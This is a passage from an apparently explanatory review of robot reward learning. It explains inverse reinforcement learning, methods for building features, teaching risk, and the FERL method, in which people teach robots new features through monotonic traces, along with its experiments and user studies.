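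Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their network needed a lot of data even in a simple world, a 32 × 32 grid of coloured objects where the reward depended on the distances to objects of two colours. Even when they supplied those distances as features, the network needed more demonstrations than an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. When they supplied only the objects' positions, it needed still more to approach the same performance. They expected this not to matter for robots that collect data autonomously, but it does matter when a person has to guide a heavy arm by hand for each demonstration.

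Finn and colleagues added regularisation (extra terms in the training objective) to narrow the choice of cost functions. They accept that a few demonstrations of a complex task may not be enough to learn a cost function that works everywhere, and suggest keeping the controller the robot learned along the way in that case. This is sensible for a robot that only has to put dishes in a rack, but a controller for one task will not make a household robot keep other liquids away from the laptop.

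*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still describes IRL as ill-posed. It also cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned in several environments can transfer to others even if the demonstrations do not fully identify it. The proof requires the environments to differ enough in how actions change the state. This is a reason to collect varied demonstrations, but the person has to provide them.

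### Building new features out of old ones

Before deep IRL became common, researchers tried to keep the weighted sum and extract the missing features from demonstrations automatically. In 2007, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, did this for route planning. Their method, MMPBoost, starts with base features for every cell of a map and repeats the following steps:

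1. Fit the weights and plan the cheapest path, with a discount for cells off the person's path so that the person's path has to win by a clear margin.
2. Label the cells on the planned path as ones that should cost more, and the cells on the person's path as ones that should cost less.
3. Train a classifier or a regression tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests on the base features, to tell the two groups apart.
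4. Apply it to every cell of the map and add its output as a new feature.

In one test of MMPBoost, a person drew routes on an aerial photograph, and the base features were little more than the greyscale image and five blurred copies of it. The best weighted sum of these features gave almost every cell the same cost, so the planner went in straight lines. MMPBoost planned routes close to the person's in an area it had not seen, and the first feature it built was largely a road detector. In another test, MMPBoost learned from 301 examples of a person driving a large off-road robot. After a few rounds, it imitated the driver better than a cost function that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests.

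In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) present FIRL, a method that picks out the relevant simple features from a large collection and combines them with "and". For example, a driver may not care much about "driving fast" or "near a police car" alone, but may strongly want to avoid both at once.

On a simulated highway with many irrelevant features, FIRL learned to drive at an average speed of 2.31, close to the expert's 2.41, while MMPBoost averaged only 1.07. Levine and colleagues explain that MMPBoost compares only two paths at a time and cannot discard irrelevant features. When they started MMPBoost with a single relevant feature, it matched the expert's average speed exactly but sometimes drove fast in the wrong lane. They ran this comparison on their own test problem, so it is better evidence of how MMPBoost can fail than of how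 often it does.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also builds rules of this kind, but treats them as uncertain. It gives every possible set of rules a prior probability, which favours small sets without fixing the number of rules in advance, and then updates these probabilities using demonstrations. In a grid world like the one with coloured objects, the method needed four rules where FIRL produced 21, and it performed better. The rule with the largest positive weight was "closer than 3 to colour 1 and closer than 2 to colour 2", which is exactly when the true reward was positive. A rule like this is much easier for a person to read and check than a neural network.

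All three methods need an expert to supply simple features covering everything that might affect the reward. That is a large assumption for a household robot, though Choi and Kim call it "a small assumption". If the simple features are height and tilt, no combination of them measures closeness to a laptop. The form of the rules also restricts what the robot can learn. Wulfmeier and colleagues built a world in which the reward depended on how many of nine neighbouring cells were blue. Describing this reward with "and" rules would take 2⁹ = 512 rules, one for each pattern of colours, but their neural network learned it well.

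Bobu and colleagues note that MMPBoost does much worse than later IRL methods when non-experts give the demonstrations, and that FIRL is unsuitable for continuous states such as the positions of a robot arm.

### Letting a teacher choose the feature

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, consider what a teacher can do when the learner lacks features. Their simplest example shows why better demonstrations may not help. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert goes right and moves back and forth between the two best cells. To the learner, this looks the same as going left and moving between the two worst. The teacher can make this mistake less harmful by giving a worse demonstration, in which it moves between the middle cell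 and its right-hand neighbour. If the learner gets the direction wrong, it then moves between the middle cell and the one on its left, where the average reward is higher than in the two worst cells.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call teaching risk. Let w* be the true weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, and let the matrix A turn the true features into those the learner observes. The teaching risk is

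ρ = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the true features that the learner cannot see, and ⟨w*, v⟩ is its effect on the reward. If the learner lacks some of the features, the risk ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the missing features. Suppose the robot lacks both height and closeness to the laptop, whose weights have magnitudes 0.6 and 0.8. The risk is then 1. Teaching the robot about height would reduce the risk to 0.8, while teaching it about the laptop instead would reduce the risk to 0.6, so the teacher should start with the laptop.

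The risk ρ also limits how badly the learner can do. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features it has, the gap between their true rewards is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature totals. In experiments on a 20 × 20 grid, the teacher had 70 features to choose from and always taught the one that reduced the risk most. Learners did significantly better than when the teacher chose at random, but slightly worse than when it simulated the effect of every possible lesson, which was much slower and required knowing how the learner learns.

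This teacher knows the true weights and exactly which features the learner lacks, and can give the learner a finished feature, for example by installing a sensor. Haug and colleagues have to limit the teacher to a fixed set of features, since otherwise the teacher could provide the whole reward function as one feature. Someone who pushes a robot away from a laptop may know which feature the robot is missing, but can't give it a function that computes that feature.

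### Teaching the feature before the reward

Bobu and colleagues argue that demonstrations are inefficient because the robot has to learn from them both what matters and how much it matters compared with everything else. Suppose someone carries a cup past a laptop, keeping it 30 centimetres away. They may consider anything beyond 30 centimetres safe, or they may want more distance but dislike a longer detour even more. The demonstration fits both explanations, which call for different features and different weights. If the robot already had the right laptop feature, it would only have to learn the weight.

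Demonstrations also leave out many of the states that would define the feature. A person carrying coffee properly never holds it over the laptop, so the robot doesn't see the states where the cup is closest to the laptop. And a demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a trajectory, not about how one state compares with the next. If the robot asks about the feature itself, the person can show it the bad states too, and how the feature changes from one state to another.

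Separating the two steps does not make a complicated feature simple to learn, because the robot still has to learn a function of the raw state. Unlike with demonstrations, the person must also know which aspect of the task is missing and be able to show it on its own. This is easy for closeness to a laptop, but Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

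When the person can teach the missing feature, the robot can also learn from the push it could not explain. FERL adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then applies the usual update to the original push. In the laptop example, this raises the laptop weight to 0.6, the same value it would have reached if the robot had started with the feature.

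## How do feature traces teach a robot a new feature?

Bobu and colleagues introduced the feature trace, a new kind of teaching, along with FERL. A person guides the robot from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they hold the robot's hand above the laptop and then move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They do not have to name the feature or say how much it matters.

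FERL runs as follows:

1. The robot plans a path with its current weights and starts to follow it.
2. When the person pushes the arm, the robot records the arm's movement away from the path, 100 times a second, until the push ends.
3. The robot estimates β̂, which is low if the push was an inefficient way to change the known features.
4. If β̂ is below the threshold ε, the robot pauses and asks for N feature traces. The designer chooses N in advance.
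5. The robot trains a neural network on the traces. The network becomes the new feature, and the robot adds it to the list with a weight of zero.
6. The robot goes back to the recorded push and updates its weights, now using the longer list.
7. The arm returns to where it was before the lesson, and the robot plans a new path and continues the task.

If β̂ is above ε, the robot skips steps 4 and 5. A new feature starts with a weight of zero, so learning it does not by itself change the robot's preferences. The push then gives the robot its first evidence of how much the feature matters.

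### What the person shows in a trace

A trace ξ is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ in which the feature never increases:

φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j

This is the monotonicity assumption. By default, FERL also assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value across all states and ends at its lowest.

A high value means the feature is strongly present, which is bad if the feature is a penalty. To teach the robot to stay near the table, the person therefore starts with the arm high up and lowers it. To teach it to keep a cup upright, they start with the cup upside down and turn it the right way up.

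To give a trace, a person only has to know which way the feature is changing. The robot could instead ask for numbers, such as how close a state is to the laptop on a scale from 0 to 1. Bobu and colleagues reject this because the robot would need a very large set of answers and people are unreliable at putting precise numbers on their preferences.

The robot also learns how far is far enough from where a trace ends. Bobu and colleagues taught one feature for a person's wish to keep the arm at a distance, especially in front of their face. The traces that moved away in front of the person were longer than those to the side, so the feature reached its lowest value farther away in front. Inconsistent traces can cause trouble. If one laptop trace ends 30 centimetres away and another, in the same direction, ends at 60, the robot learns from the first that the feature is at its lowest at 30 centimetres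 and from the second that it is still falling there. The network cannot fit both and has to compromise.

Traces should also differ from one another, because repeating the same trace teaches the robot nothing new. For the laptop, the person moves the arm away in several directions and from several heights, which shows the robot that horizontal distance matters and height does not. If the laptop may move later, the person also has to give traces with the laptop in different places.

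### From traces to training pairs

FERL turns the traces into comparisons between two states. The first kind comes from monotonicity, which means that for any two states in the same trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. A trace with *m* states gives m(m − 1)/2 of these ordered pairs. In the robot experiments by Bobu and colleagues, traces had 31 states on average, so a typical trace gives 465 pairs and ten traces give 4,650.

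These pairs are far from independent, since they all come from ten movements. Within a trace, the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the other 435. The extra comparisons are still useful because people's hands wobble, so two neighbouring states may be in the wrong order. A state near the start of the trace almost certainly has a higher value than one near the end.

Ordered pairs compare positions within a trace, but not across traces. Suppose two traces each start directly above a laptop and end well clear of it, and the network's output falls from 10 to 5 along the first and from 4 to 0 along the second. Every pair is ordered correctly, but the robot rates the start of the second trace (4) as less close to the laptop than the end of the first (5).

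FERL therefore adds equality pairs. All the starts should have the same high value, so it pairs each start with every other start. It does the same with the ends. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends.

### How the network learns from the pairs

The new feature is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It takes in the raw state and gives out a single number that is never negative. FERL converts the outputs for two states into a probability that the first has the higher value:

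P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and two options, with the feature in place of the reward. The probability depends only on the difference between the two outputs. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.88 when the first is higher by 2.

Training minimises a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the pairs. For ordered pairs, where s comes before s′ in the trace, the loss is

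L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′)

A pair with outputs of 3 and 1 adds 0.13 to this loss if the outputs are in the right order and 2.13 if they are reversed, so training changes the network most where it has the order wrong.

For equality pairs, the network should be unable to tell which state has the higher value, so the loss includes both directions:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

Each term in this sum is smallest when both probabilities are 0.5, which happens when the two outputs are equal. Equal outputs add 1.39 to the sum, and outputs that differ by 2 add 2.25. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the squared difference between the outputs, a more obvious way to make them equal, but this gave worse results.

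The total loss is

L = L_ord + λL_equiv

where λ sets how much the equality pairs count.

### Why the equality pairs need extra weight

Ten traces give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equality pairs. Bobu and colleagues found that this imbalance could lead training to a poor solution, in which different traces start and end at very different values. To offset it, they included each equality pair five times and set λ to 10. This gives the equality pairs roughly the influence of 90 × 5 × 10 = 4,500 pairs, close to the number of ordered pairs.

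Copying the equality pairs makes the network encounter them more often, which a larger λ would not do. Training goes through the data in batches of 32 pairs and adjusts the network after each batch. Without the copies, more than half of the batches would contain no equality pair. A larger λ would have no effect in those batches and would cause a sudden large adjustment in the others. With the copies, a batch contains nearly three equality pairs on average.

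### Why FERL rescales the feature

The ordering loss keeps falling as the gaps between outputs widen, so the scale on which the network ends up is arbitrary. One network's outputs may run from 0 to 10 and another's from 2 to 7. FERL keeps track of the lowest and highest outputs on the training data and uses them to put the finished feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

φ_scaled(s) = (φ(s) − φ_min) / (φ_max − φ_min)

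FERL computes the loss from the network's unscaled outputs. If the outputs were confined to between 0 and 1 from the beginning, no two could differ by more than 1, and P(s ≻ s′) could never exceed e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, even if the hand were directly above the laptop in s and well clear of it in s′. The loss would also be lowest if the network gave a value of 1 to at least the first third of a trace and 0 to at least the last third, since that would widen the gap for the largest number of pairs. A network flexible enough to do this would turn a gradual feature into something close to an on/off switch.

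Rescaling fixes the feature's two end values at 1 and 0 but not the values in between, and many different decreasing curves satisfy the monotonicity assumption. The loss tends to spread the outputs over the states in the trace. If the robot records states at regular intervals, a person who moves slowly near the laptop and quickly farther away provides more states near the laptop. The learned feature may then fall more steeply there, even if the person did not intend that.

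### Traces that start or end partway

Some features have states that no trace can label correctly under FERL's default assumptions. Suppose a tablet lies on the same table as the laptop, and the person considers a spill on the tablet half as bad as one on the laptop. The feature should be 1 above the laptop, 0.5 above the tablet and 0 elsewhere. A trace that starts above the laptop cannot include the tablet, because the feature would fall to 0 on the way and then rise again. A trace that starts above the tablet is monotonic, but by default FERL would give its start the same value as a start above the laptop.

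Bobu and colleagues let the person correct this by giving relative values for the start and end of a trace, v₀ and vₙ. The person gives these as percentages, because people find decimal fractions hard to specify. The defaults are 100% for the start and 0% for the end. Before comparing starts with starts and ends with ends, FERL shifts the outputs:

φ′(s₀) = φ(s₀) + (1 − v₀)(φ_max − φ_min)

φ′(sₙ) = φ(sₙ) − vₙ(φ_max − φ_min)

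If the network's outputs currently run from 0 to 10, the output above the tablet should be 5. With v₀ = 50%, FERL adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the tablet's output, which gives 10, the same as the output above the laptop. The equality loss is therefore lowest when the tablet's value is half the laptop's. The ordered pairs stay the same, because the feature still falls along the trace.

Only one of the six features in the robot experiments needed relative values. It penalised the arm for being above either of two objects and, less strongly, for passing between them. Some traces moved outwards from the objects as usual. Others started on the line between the objects and moved away at right angles, with the starting value given as a percentage. Bobu and colleagues also suggest a trace that runs along the line between the objects, with the same value at both ends. Strictly, this violates monotonicity,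 because a feature that falls along a trace cannot end at its starting value. They acknowledge that their traces fit the assumptions only approximately, and the robot learned this feature least accurately.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) adds "no preference" traces, along which the feature should not change. The method builds on FERL's loss and also lets people make traces by moving objects instead of the robot. The "no preference" traces are used to teach a feature that depends on the situation. The robot should avoid the laptop when it carries an open cup, but not when the cup is closed. It receives ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one, whose states should all have the same value. In tests, two networks that represent the scene as a graph of objects had almost no error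 for the closed cup. FERL's original network learned the same feature for both cups, because its input does not include whether a cup is open.

### From the new feature to a new path

In the laptop example, the unexplained push raised the path's summed height from 2.0 to 2.6. Suppose that the learned laptop feature has a total of 4 along the robot's original path and 1 along the path that the person pushed it towards. FERL updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which after a lesson is the new one. With α = 0.5, its weight becomes

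0 − 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 1.5

The height weight stays at 1.0, instead of falling as it did without the laptop feature.

Before the lesson, the robot preferred its own path, because the pushed path had a height penalty of 2.6 instead of 2.0. Now the penalties for height and the laptop add up to 2.0 + 1.5 × 4 = 8.0 for the original path and 2.6 + 1.5 × 1 = 4.1 for the pushed one. A path that goes around the laptop at the original height, without the accidental lift, has a penalty of 2.0 + 1.5 × 1 = 3.5, so the robot prefers it to both if the arm can follow it.

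The new weight depends on the feature's scale. The same push gave the hand-written laptop feature in the earlier example a weight of only 0.6, because that feature's total fell by 1.2 instead of 3. The push moves the two paths' penalties apart by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 with the hand-written feature and by 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 with the learned one. Doubling a feature's values doubles both the weight and the difference that the weight multiplies, so a push has four times the effect.

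If the robot used unscaled outputs between 0 and 10, the laptop totals would be 40 and 10. The push would set the weight to 15 and separate the paths by 450 points. A robot that penalises height by only 2 or 3 points would accept almost any detour to avoid the laptop. Rescaling the outputs prevents this and makes the weights of different features easier to compare.

If the robot still passes too close to the laptop, the person can push it again. The robot's features now account for such a push, so it should raise the weight on the laptop feature without asking for more traces.

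### Teaching all the features before the task

In the online version of FERL, the robot already has some features and asks for another when a person's push doesn't fit them. Bobu and colleagues also describe an offline version, in which the robot starts with no features. A person teaches it one feature at a time with traces, then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. A designer might do this before selling a robot, or an owner might do it to set the robot up for their home.

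The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot uses the demonstrations only to learn the weights, by maximum entropy IRL. For each demonstration, it plans its own best path between the same start and goal, compares the feature totals of the two paths and adjusts the weights. In the experiments, it repeated this 50 times. With three features, the robot has to learn three weights from the demonstrations, while the neural network that Bobu and colleagues trained on demonstrations alone had about 20,000 parameters.

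The offline version does not need β̂, because the robot does not have to detect that a feature is missing. But the person has to think of every relevant feature in advance, just as designers do when they write a list by hand. If the person forgets one, the online version can add it later. Both versions learn a feature the same way, and Bobu and colleagues note that the learned features would work with any other kind of feedback that uses features, such as asking people which of two paths they prefer.

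### What the method requires of the person

The person has to know what they were correcting and be able to separate it from everything else. For example, they may push the robot's arm because the cup is both tilting and close to the laptop. If their traces straighten the cup while moving it away, the robot may learn a single feature that mixes the two. It then could not give tilt and closeness different weights in a later task.

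The robot must also be able to compute the feature from a single state. In these experiments, the state contained positions and orientations but no speeds. Bobu and colleagues motivate FERL partly with the example of a passenger who wants a car to slow down in curves, but the passenger could not teach the car this with traces unless the state included speed. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to find it harder to give a good variety of traces for a feature like slowing down near objects.

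Features that change abruptly are hard to teach with traces too. Suppose the arm must never cross a certain line on the table. The feature is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so most pairs of states in a trace have equal values. The definition of a trace allows equal values, but the ordering loss pushes the values in every pair apart. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may find such constraints cumbersome to teach.

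Finally, the person must be able to move the robot through the whole range of the feature, including the states they most want it to avoid. People can move small arms by hand, but larger robots may need a remote control or a simulation. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) points out that traces on a real arm can require people to put it in unsafe positions. A trace for the laptop feature starts with the cup directly above the laptop, and one for personal distance starts with the arm in front of someone's face. Physical limits also restrict what people can show. The UR5e arm in this research could sense pushes only at its hand, so people could not reposition its other joints separately.

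Ngui and colleagues' alternative is a virtual arm that the person sees through a headset and moves with a controller or hand gestures. They collected 20 traces for each of three features and repeatedly trained FERL on ten chosen at random. The features learned from virtual traces had errors similar to those learned from traces on the real arm. For the laptop feature, the average error was lower with the virtual arm. They attribute this to a translucent column displayed above the laptop, which made it easier to start a trace in the right place when the arm was high up. They gave all the traces themselves, so the comparison does not show how well people without robotics experience would manage with either arm.

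## How many traces does a feature take, and can non-experts give them?

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL in two stages. First, an expert who knew how the algorithm worked gave traces on a real seven-joint arm. Then twelve people who had never used FERL gave traces in a simulator. In both stages, the researchers measured how accurate the learned features were and whether they led to better rewards than learning from demonstrations alone.

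### Six features taught by an expert

The researchers wrote a formula for each of six features, and the expert tried to convey it to the robot through traces:

- Table height: how high the robot's hand is above the table.
- Cup tilt: how far the cup leans from upright.
- Laptop: horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 centimetres.
- Moved laptop: the same formula, but the test puts the laptop where it never stood during teaching.
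- Personal distance: closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front of them as to their side.
- Between objects: closeness to either of two objects, with a weaker penalty for passing between them.

The researchers had the formulas, so they could calculate how wrong each learned feature was. They picked 10,000 states at random from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace, and averaged the squared difference between the learned value and the correct one. They then divided this average by the error of an untrained network, so a score of 1 is no better than random and 0 is perfect.

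The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the space between objects. To see how many a robot needs, the researchers trained networks on random subsets of these traces, drawing ten subsets of each size they tested.

Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. Other features needed more, especially the space between objects. Across all six features, the error fell as the number of traces rose (F(8,526) = 21.14, p < 0.0001). With the largest sets of traces, the error was far below that of an untrained network (F(1,113) = 372.01, p < 0.0001). Larger sets also gave more consistent results (p = 0.0072), so with enough traces it mattered less which ones the robot got. But all the sets came from the same expert recordings, so they don't show how much results vary between teachers.

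With ten traces, plots of most of the learned features closely resembled plots of the formulas. For the space between objects, the robot learned roughly where the two objects were but missed the finer detail. It learned that detail when the researchers removed the positions of the arm's other joints from its input, so a shortage of traces was only part of the problem.

The figure of four traces is also for well-chosen traces. Before recording, the researchers worked out what an informative set would look like for each feature, including where the traces should start. Bobu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way for the robot to do some of this planning. It would train several networks on the traces it already has, find states where the networks disagree, and ask for new traces that start there.

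### Traces against demonstrations when one feature is missing

To test whether an accurate feature also improves the reward, the researchers compared FERL with ME-IRL, the baseline that uses a neural network to learn a reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop in the first task, table height in the second and personal distance in the third. One of the two features it had was always cup tilt, which had a true weight of zero, so the robot also had to learn to ignore it. The other feature it had and the missing one had equal weights.

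The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations per task, with varied starting points and goals, because a careless choice of demonstrations would have made ME-IRL look worse than it is. Some demonstrations focused on the missing feature, some on the known one, and some required balancing the two.

Each demonstration contained 61 states on average. Bobu and colleagues reported an average of 39 states per trace in their 2021 conference paper but 31 in the 2022 journal version, although the experiments appear to be the same. By either figure, ten demonstrations contained more states (610) than ten traces (390 or 310). FERL also received the expert's pushes, which it used to set the weights.

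The researchers compared the methods in three ways. To test reward accuracy, they scaled each learned reward from 0 to 1 and measured its squared error over the 10,000 test states. To test behaviour, they had the robot plan paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. They scored each path with the true reward and divided by the score of the best possible path. All the rewards were negative, so a ratio of 1 is ideal and a higher one is worse. For example, if the best path scores −20 and the robot's path scores −25, the ratio is 1.25. Third, they calculated how probable each learned reward made a set of 100 ideal paths.

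FERL learned a reward closer to the true one than ME-IRL did, whatever the amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.53, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, but ME-IRL's showed no such trend with up to ten demonstrations. ME-IRL's results also depended more on which demonstrations it received (p = 0.0254), which suggests that it was fitting their accidental details. Plots of its rewards show that ME-IRL located the laptop or the person roughly but did not balance the features correctly. FERL also produced better paths (F(1,596) = 14.98, p = 0.0001) and gave the ideal paths a higher probability.

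The advantage was much clearer for reward accuracy than for behaviour. One likely reason is that a good path would never visit many of the test states, such as those directly above the laptop, where the laptop traces start. A person watching the robot would see only its paths, so the smaller advantage in behaviour is what matters to them.

Ten demonstrations are also very little data for a neural network. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that ME-IRL might become less erratic with more demonstrations, but the person would have to provide them.

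### Building the whole reward from nothing

The researchers tested the offline version of FERL, in which the robot starts with no features, on three rewards. The first used only table height, the second added closeness to the laptop, and the third also added personal distance. Each reward weighted its features equally. The table gives the largest amounts of data, with state counts calculated from averages of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration.

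| Features in the reward | Data for FERL | Data for ME-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (about 370 states) | 10 demonstrations (640 states) |
| Two | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (about 750 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) |
| Three | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 states) | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) |

When the reward depended only on table height, ME-IRL learned it well once it had enough demonstrations, and its paths were as good as FERL's. This is the easiest case because the height of the hand is already one of the numbers in the raw state. With two or three features, ME-IRL again learned that the laptop and the person mattered but did not weight the features correctly, and FERL's rewards were more accurate. Across the three tasks, FERL had the lower reward error (F(1,535) = 148.84, p < 0.0001).

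The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Across all three tasks, the quality of the paths did not differ significantly between the methods. Bobu and colleagues suspected that including the single-feature task obscured a difference, so they repeated the analysis without it and found one (F(1,397) = 5.75). They report p = 0.0097, though that F value corresponds to about 0.017. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but a test chosen after a null result is less convincing than a planned one.

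The researchers also tried a simpler baseline on these tasks, a weighted sum of up to ten randomly initialised networks. It did consistently worse than ME-IRL with a trained network, so they used the latter in their main comparisons with FERL.

### Twelve people with a mouse

The researchers had planned to have newcomers guide the real arm, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. Participants instead used a mouse to drag a simulated copy of the arm and pressed buttons to record, save or discard each trace. The twelve participants, eleven of them men, were aged 18 to 30 and came from the university campus. All had a technical background.

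The participants received a good deal of preparation. Each had an instruction video and a manual with examples of traces that teach well or badly. Each then practised for ten minutes on a feature for distance from a person. The researchers showed the correct feature as a coloured 3D plot and answered questions while the participant gave ten traces. They then trained a network on the traces, plotted the result, and explained what had gone well or badly. They offered everyone another try, but nobody took it.

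Each participant then gave ten traces for each of three features: table height, closeness to the laptop and personal distance. They got no feedback until they had finished all three. For comparison, the researchers gave their own traces in the same simulator and used untrained networks as a lower bound.

The participants' features were far more accurate than the untrained networks (p < 0.0001). The researchers' own features were more accurate still, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0964). With only twelve participants, the lack of a significant difference does not show that newcomers teach as well as experts. Bobu and colleagues conclude only that the participants' features were much closer to expert quality than to random.

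The error score may also be a little unfair to the participants, because it measures how well they reproduced the researchers' formula. Someone who wants the arm to stay 40 centimetres from a laptop may end their traces there. They would score worse than someone who stops at 30, even though the robot has learned what they want. Ngui and colleagues noticed something like this in 2024 when they taught personal distance themselves. The feature they taught covered a wider area than the formula, which they attributed to the person preferring the robot to stay farther away.

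After teaching, participants answered eight survey questions on a seven-point scale. They then saw plots of what the robot had learned and answered the same questions again, plus three new ones. On the whole, they found it easy to think of traces, believed they understood how the traces affected the feature, and thought they had taught successfully. There was weaker evidence that they thought teaching took little effort or time and caused little stress. Bobu and colleagues caution that people in a study may be inclined to answer positively.

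After seeing the plots, participants tended to be more confident that they had taught well, and several were surprised at how much the robot had learned from so few traces. Their main complaint was about the mouse. They knew which traces they wanted to give but had trouble producing them on the screen. One wrote, "With manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier."

People also had some idea of how well they were doing. Participants who scored better than average on all three features were more certain, before they saw the plots, that the robot had learned the right thing (p = 0.001). They also felt more successful (p = 0.0203) and found the teaching easier (p = 0.0202), although these two results would not be significant after correcting for the number of questions. If the first result holds up, a robot could ask people how confident they are in their traces before it relies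 on a new feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest another check, in which the robot shows the person the learned feature, or the behaviour it leads to, and lets them reject it.

### Rewards built on the participants' features

An imperfect feature may still be good enough for learning a reward. Bobu and colleagues ran the same two comparisons with ME-IRL using the participants' features, and the results differed.

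With FERL, the robot had exact formulas for two features and learned the missing third from a participant's traces. The resulting reward was significantly more accurate than ME-IRL's (F(1,62) = 41.25, p < 0.0001).

When the robot had to build the whole reward from the participants' features, FERL had no reliable advantage. The error did not differ significantly between the methods across the rewards with one, two and three features. Bobu and colleagues think the simulator may be the reason, because people had to judge distances in a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen.

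How much of the reward participants had to supply probably mattered too. When one feature was missing, an exact formula provided one of the two features that counted, however poor the traces were. When the robot started from nothing, every feature came from traces drawn with a mouse. In that case, FERL gives the robot a reward with the right structure but inaccurate features, and Bobu and colleagues warn that wrong features can make the reward worse. This matters when choosing between the online and offline versions because, on this evidence, a newcomer can usefully add a feature to a robot whose other features work, but there is no good evidence yet that a newcomer can set up a robot from scratch.

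ME-IRL had an advantage in both comparisons because its demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm. The researchers used these because demonstrations would have been very difficult to give in the simulator. Newcomers using a mouse would presumably have given worse ones, so FERL might have come out ahead if newcomers had supplied all the data, but neither comparison tested this.

But FERL also had expert help. The participants supplied only the traces. To teach the robot the feature weights, an expert gave corrections when one feature was missing and demonstrations when the robot started with no features. A non-expert's clumsy correction could give even a good feature the wrong weight.

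The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away from a laptop has to work out for themselves what bothered them before they can teach it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people can teach features they know only implicitly. No participant went through the full procedure, from the unexplained push to the robot's new path. All the participants had a technical background, so the study did not test how other people would do.

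### Time and effort on a real arm

The FERL results include the number of traces but not how long they took. In the practice session, ten traces, the explanations, the network training and the feedback all fit into ten minutes, so a rough upper limit is one minute per trace on average, even with a mouse.

No study up to October 2026 appears to have measured how long ordinary users take to give feature traces on a real arm, or how tiring they find it. In the follow-up work closest to FERL, Ngui and colleagues compared a real arm with a virtual one in 2024 and then planned a study with non-experts, but in 2026 they again gave all the traces themselves and left a user study for later.

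In their 2026 experiments, when the traces came from moving the arm, all the networks they tried eventually learned to avoid the laptop, but one of the networks that represent the scene as a graph needed more traces than the rest. The number of traces therefore depends on the network as well as the feature, and FERL's figure of four traces for a laptop may not hold for a robot with a different network.

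Research on demonstrations gives a better idea of the physical work, since people guide the arm by hand in much the same way. Merker and colleagues asked twelve people to demonstrate a coffee-carrying task on a real arm, and the average demonstration took 14.6 to 17.3 seconds, depending on what the robot had told them. At that rate, ten traces would take about two and a half to three minutes of movement. A trace might be quicker because it covers only part of a task, but the estimate leaves out the time to think of a useful trace and move the arm to its starting position. The participants also had moderate experience with robots and had practised first.

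The participants who blamed the mouse may well have been right. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared three ways of demonstrating a task on a real arm: guiding it by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a kind of joystick that controls movement and rotation in three dimensions. The twelve participants were computer science and engineering students, half of whom described themselves as experts in training robots. They practised each method until they felt confident, and needed less practice for guiding by hand than for the other two (p = 0.038).

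Participants also rated guiding by hand as the most intuitive method, but most would not have chosen it for collecting a lot of data, because it is physically tiring. This is less of a problem for FERL, since ten traces take little effort. It would matter more to someone who wanted to teach a robot many features in one sitting.

Li and colleagues also trained robots on demonstrations from a single person who had practised all three methods equally. Robots trained on demonstrations given by hand were the most successful at opening a drawer and turning over a glass. They did worse at pressing down the top of a sanitiser bottle, because a recording of the arm's positions does not capture how hard the person pushed. This problem should not affect traces for features like closeness to a laptop, which don't involve force. The other two methods covered a wider variety of states, which might help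 with traces.

*DexDirect* (2026) reports a similar advantage for guiding the arm directly. Direct guidance scored 2.01 on a combined measure of workload, where lower is better, while two systems that control the robot remotely scored 3.08 and 3.81. Both differences were significant. Mental demand was 1.77 with direct guidance and 3.19 with the better remote system, and frustration was 1.47 and 2.79. People guiding the arm directly did not have to work out how their movements would translate into the robot's, but they had to move the arm themselves, which might be harder for someone with little strength or limited movement.

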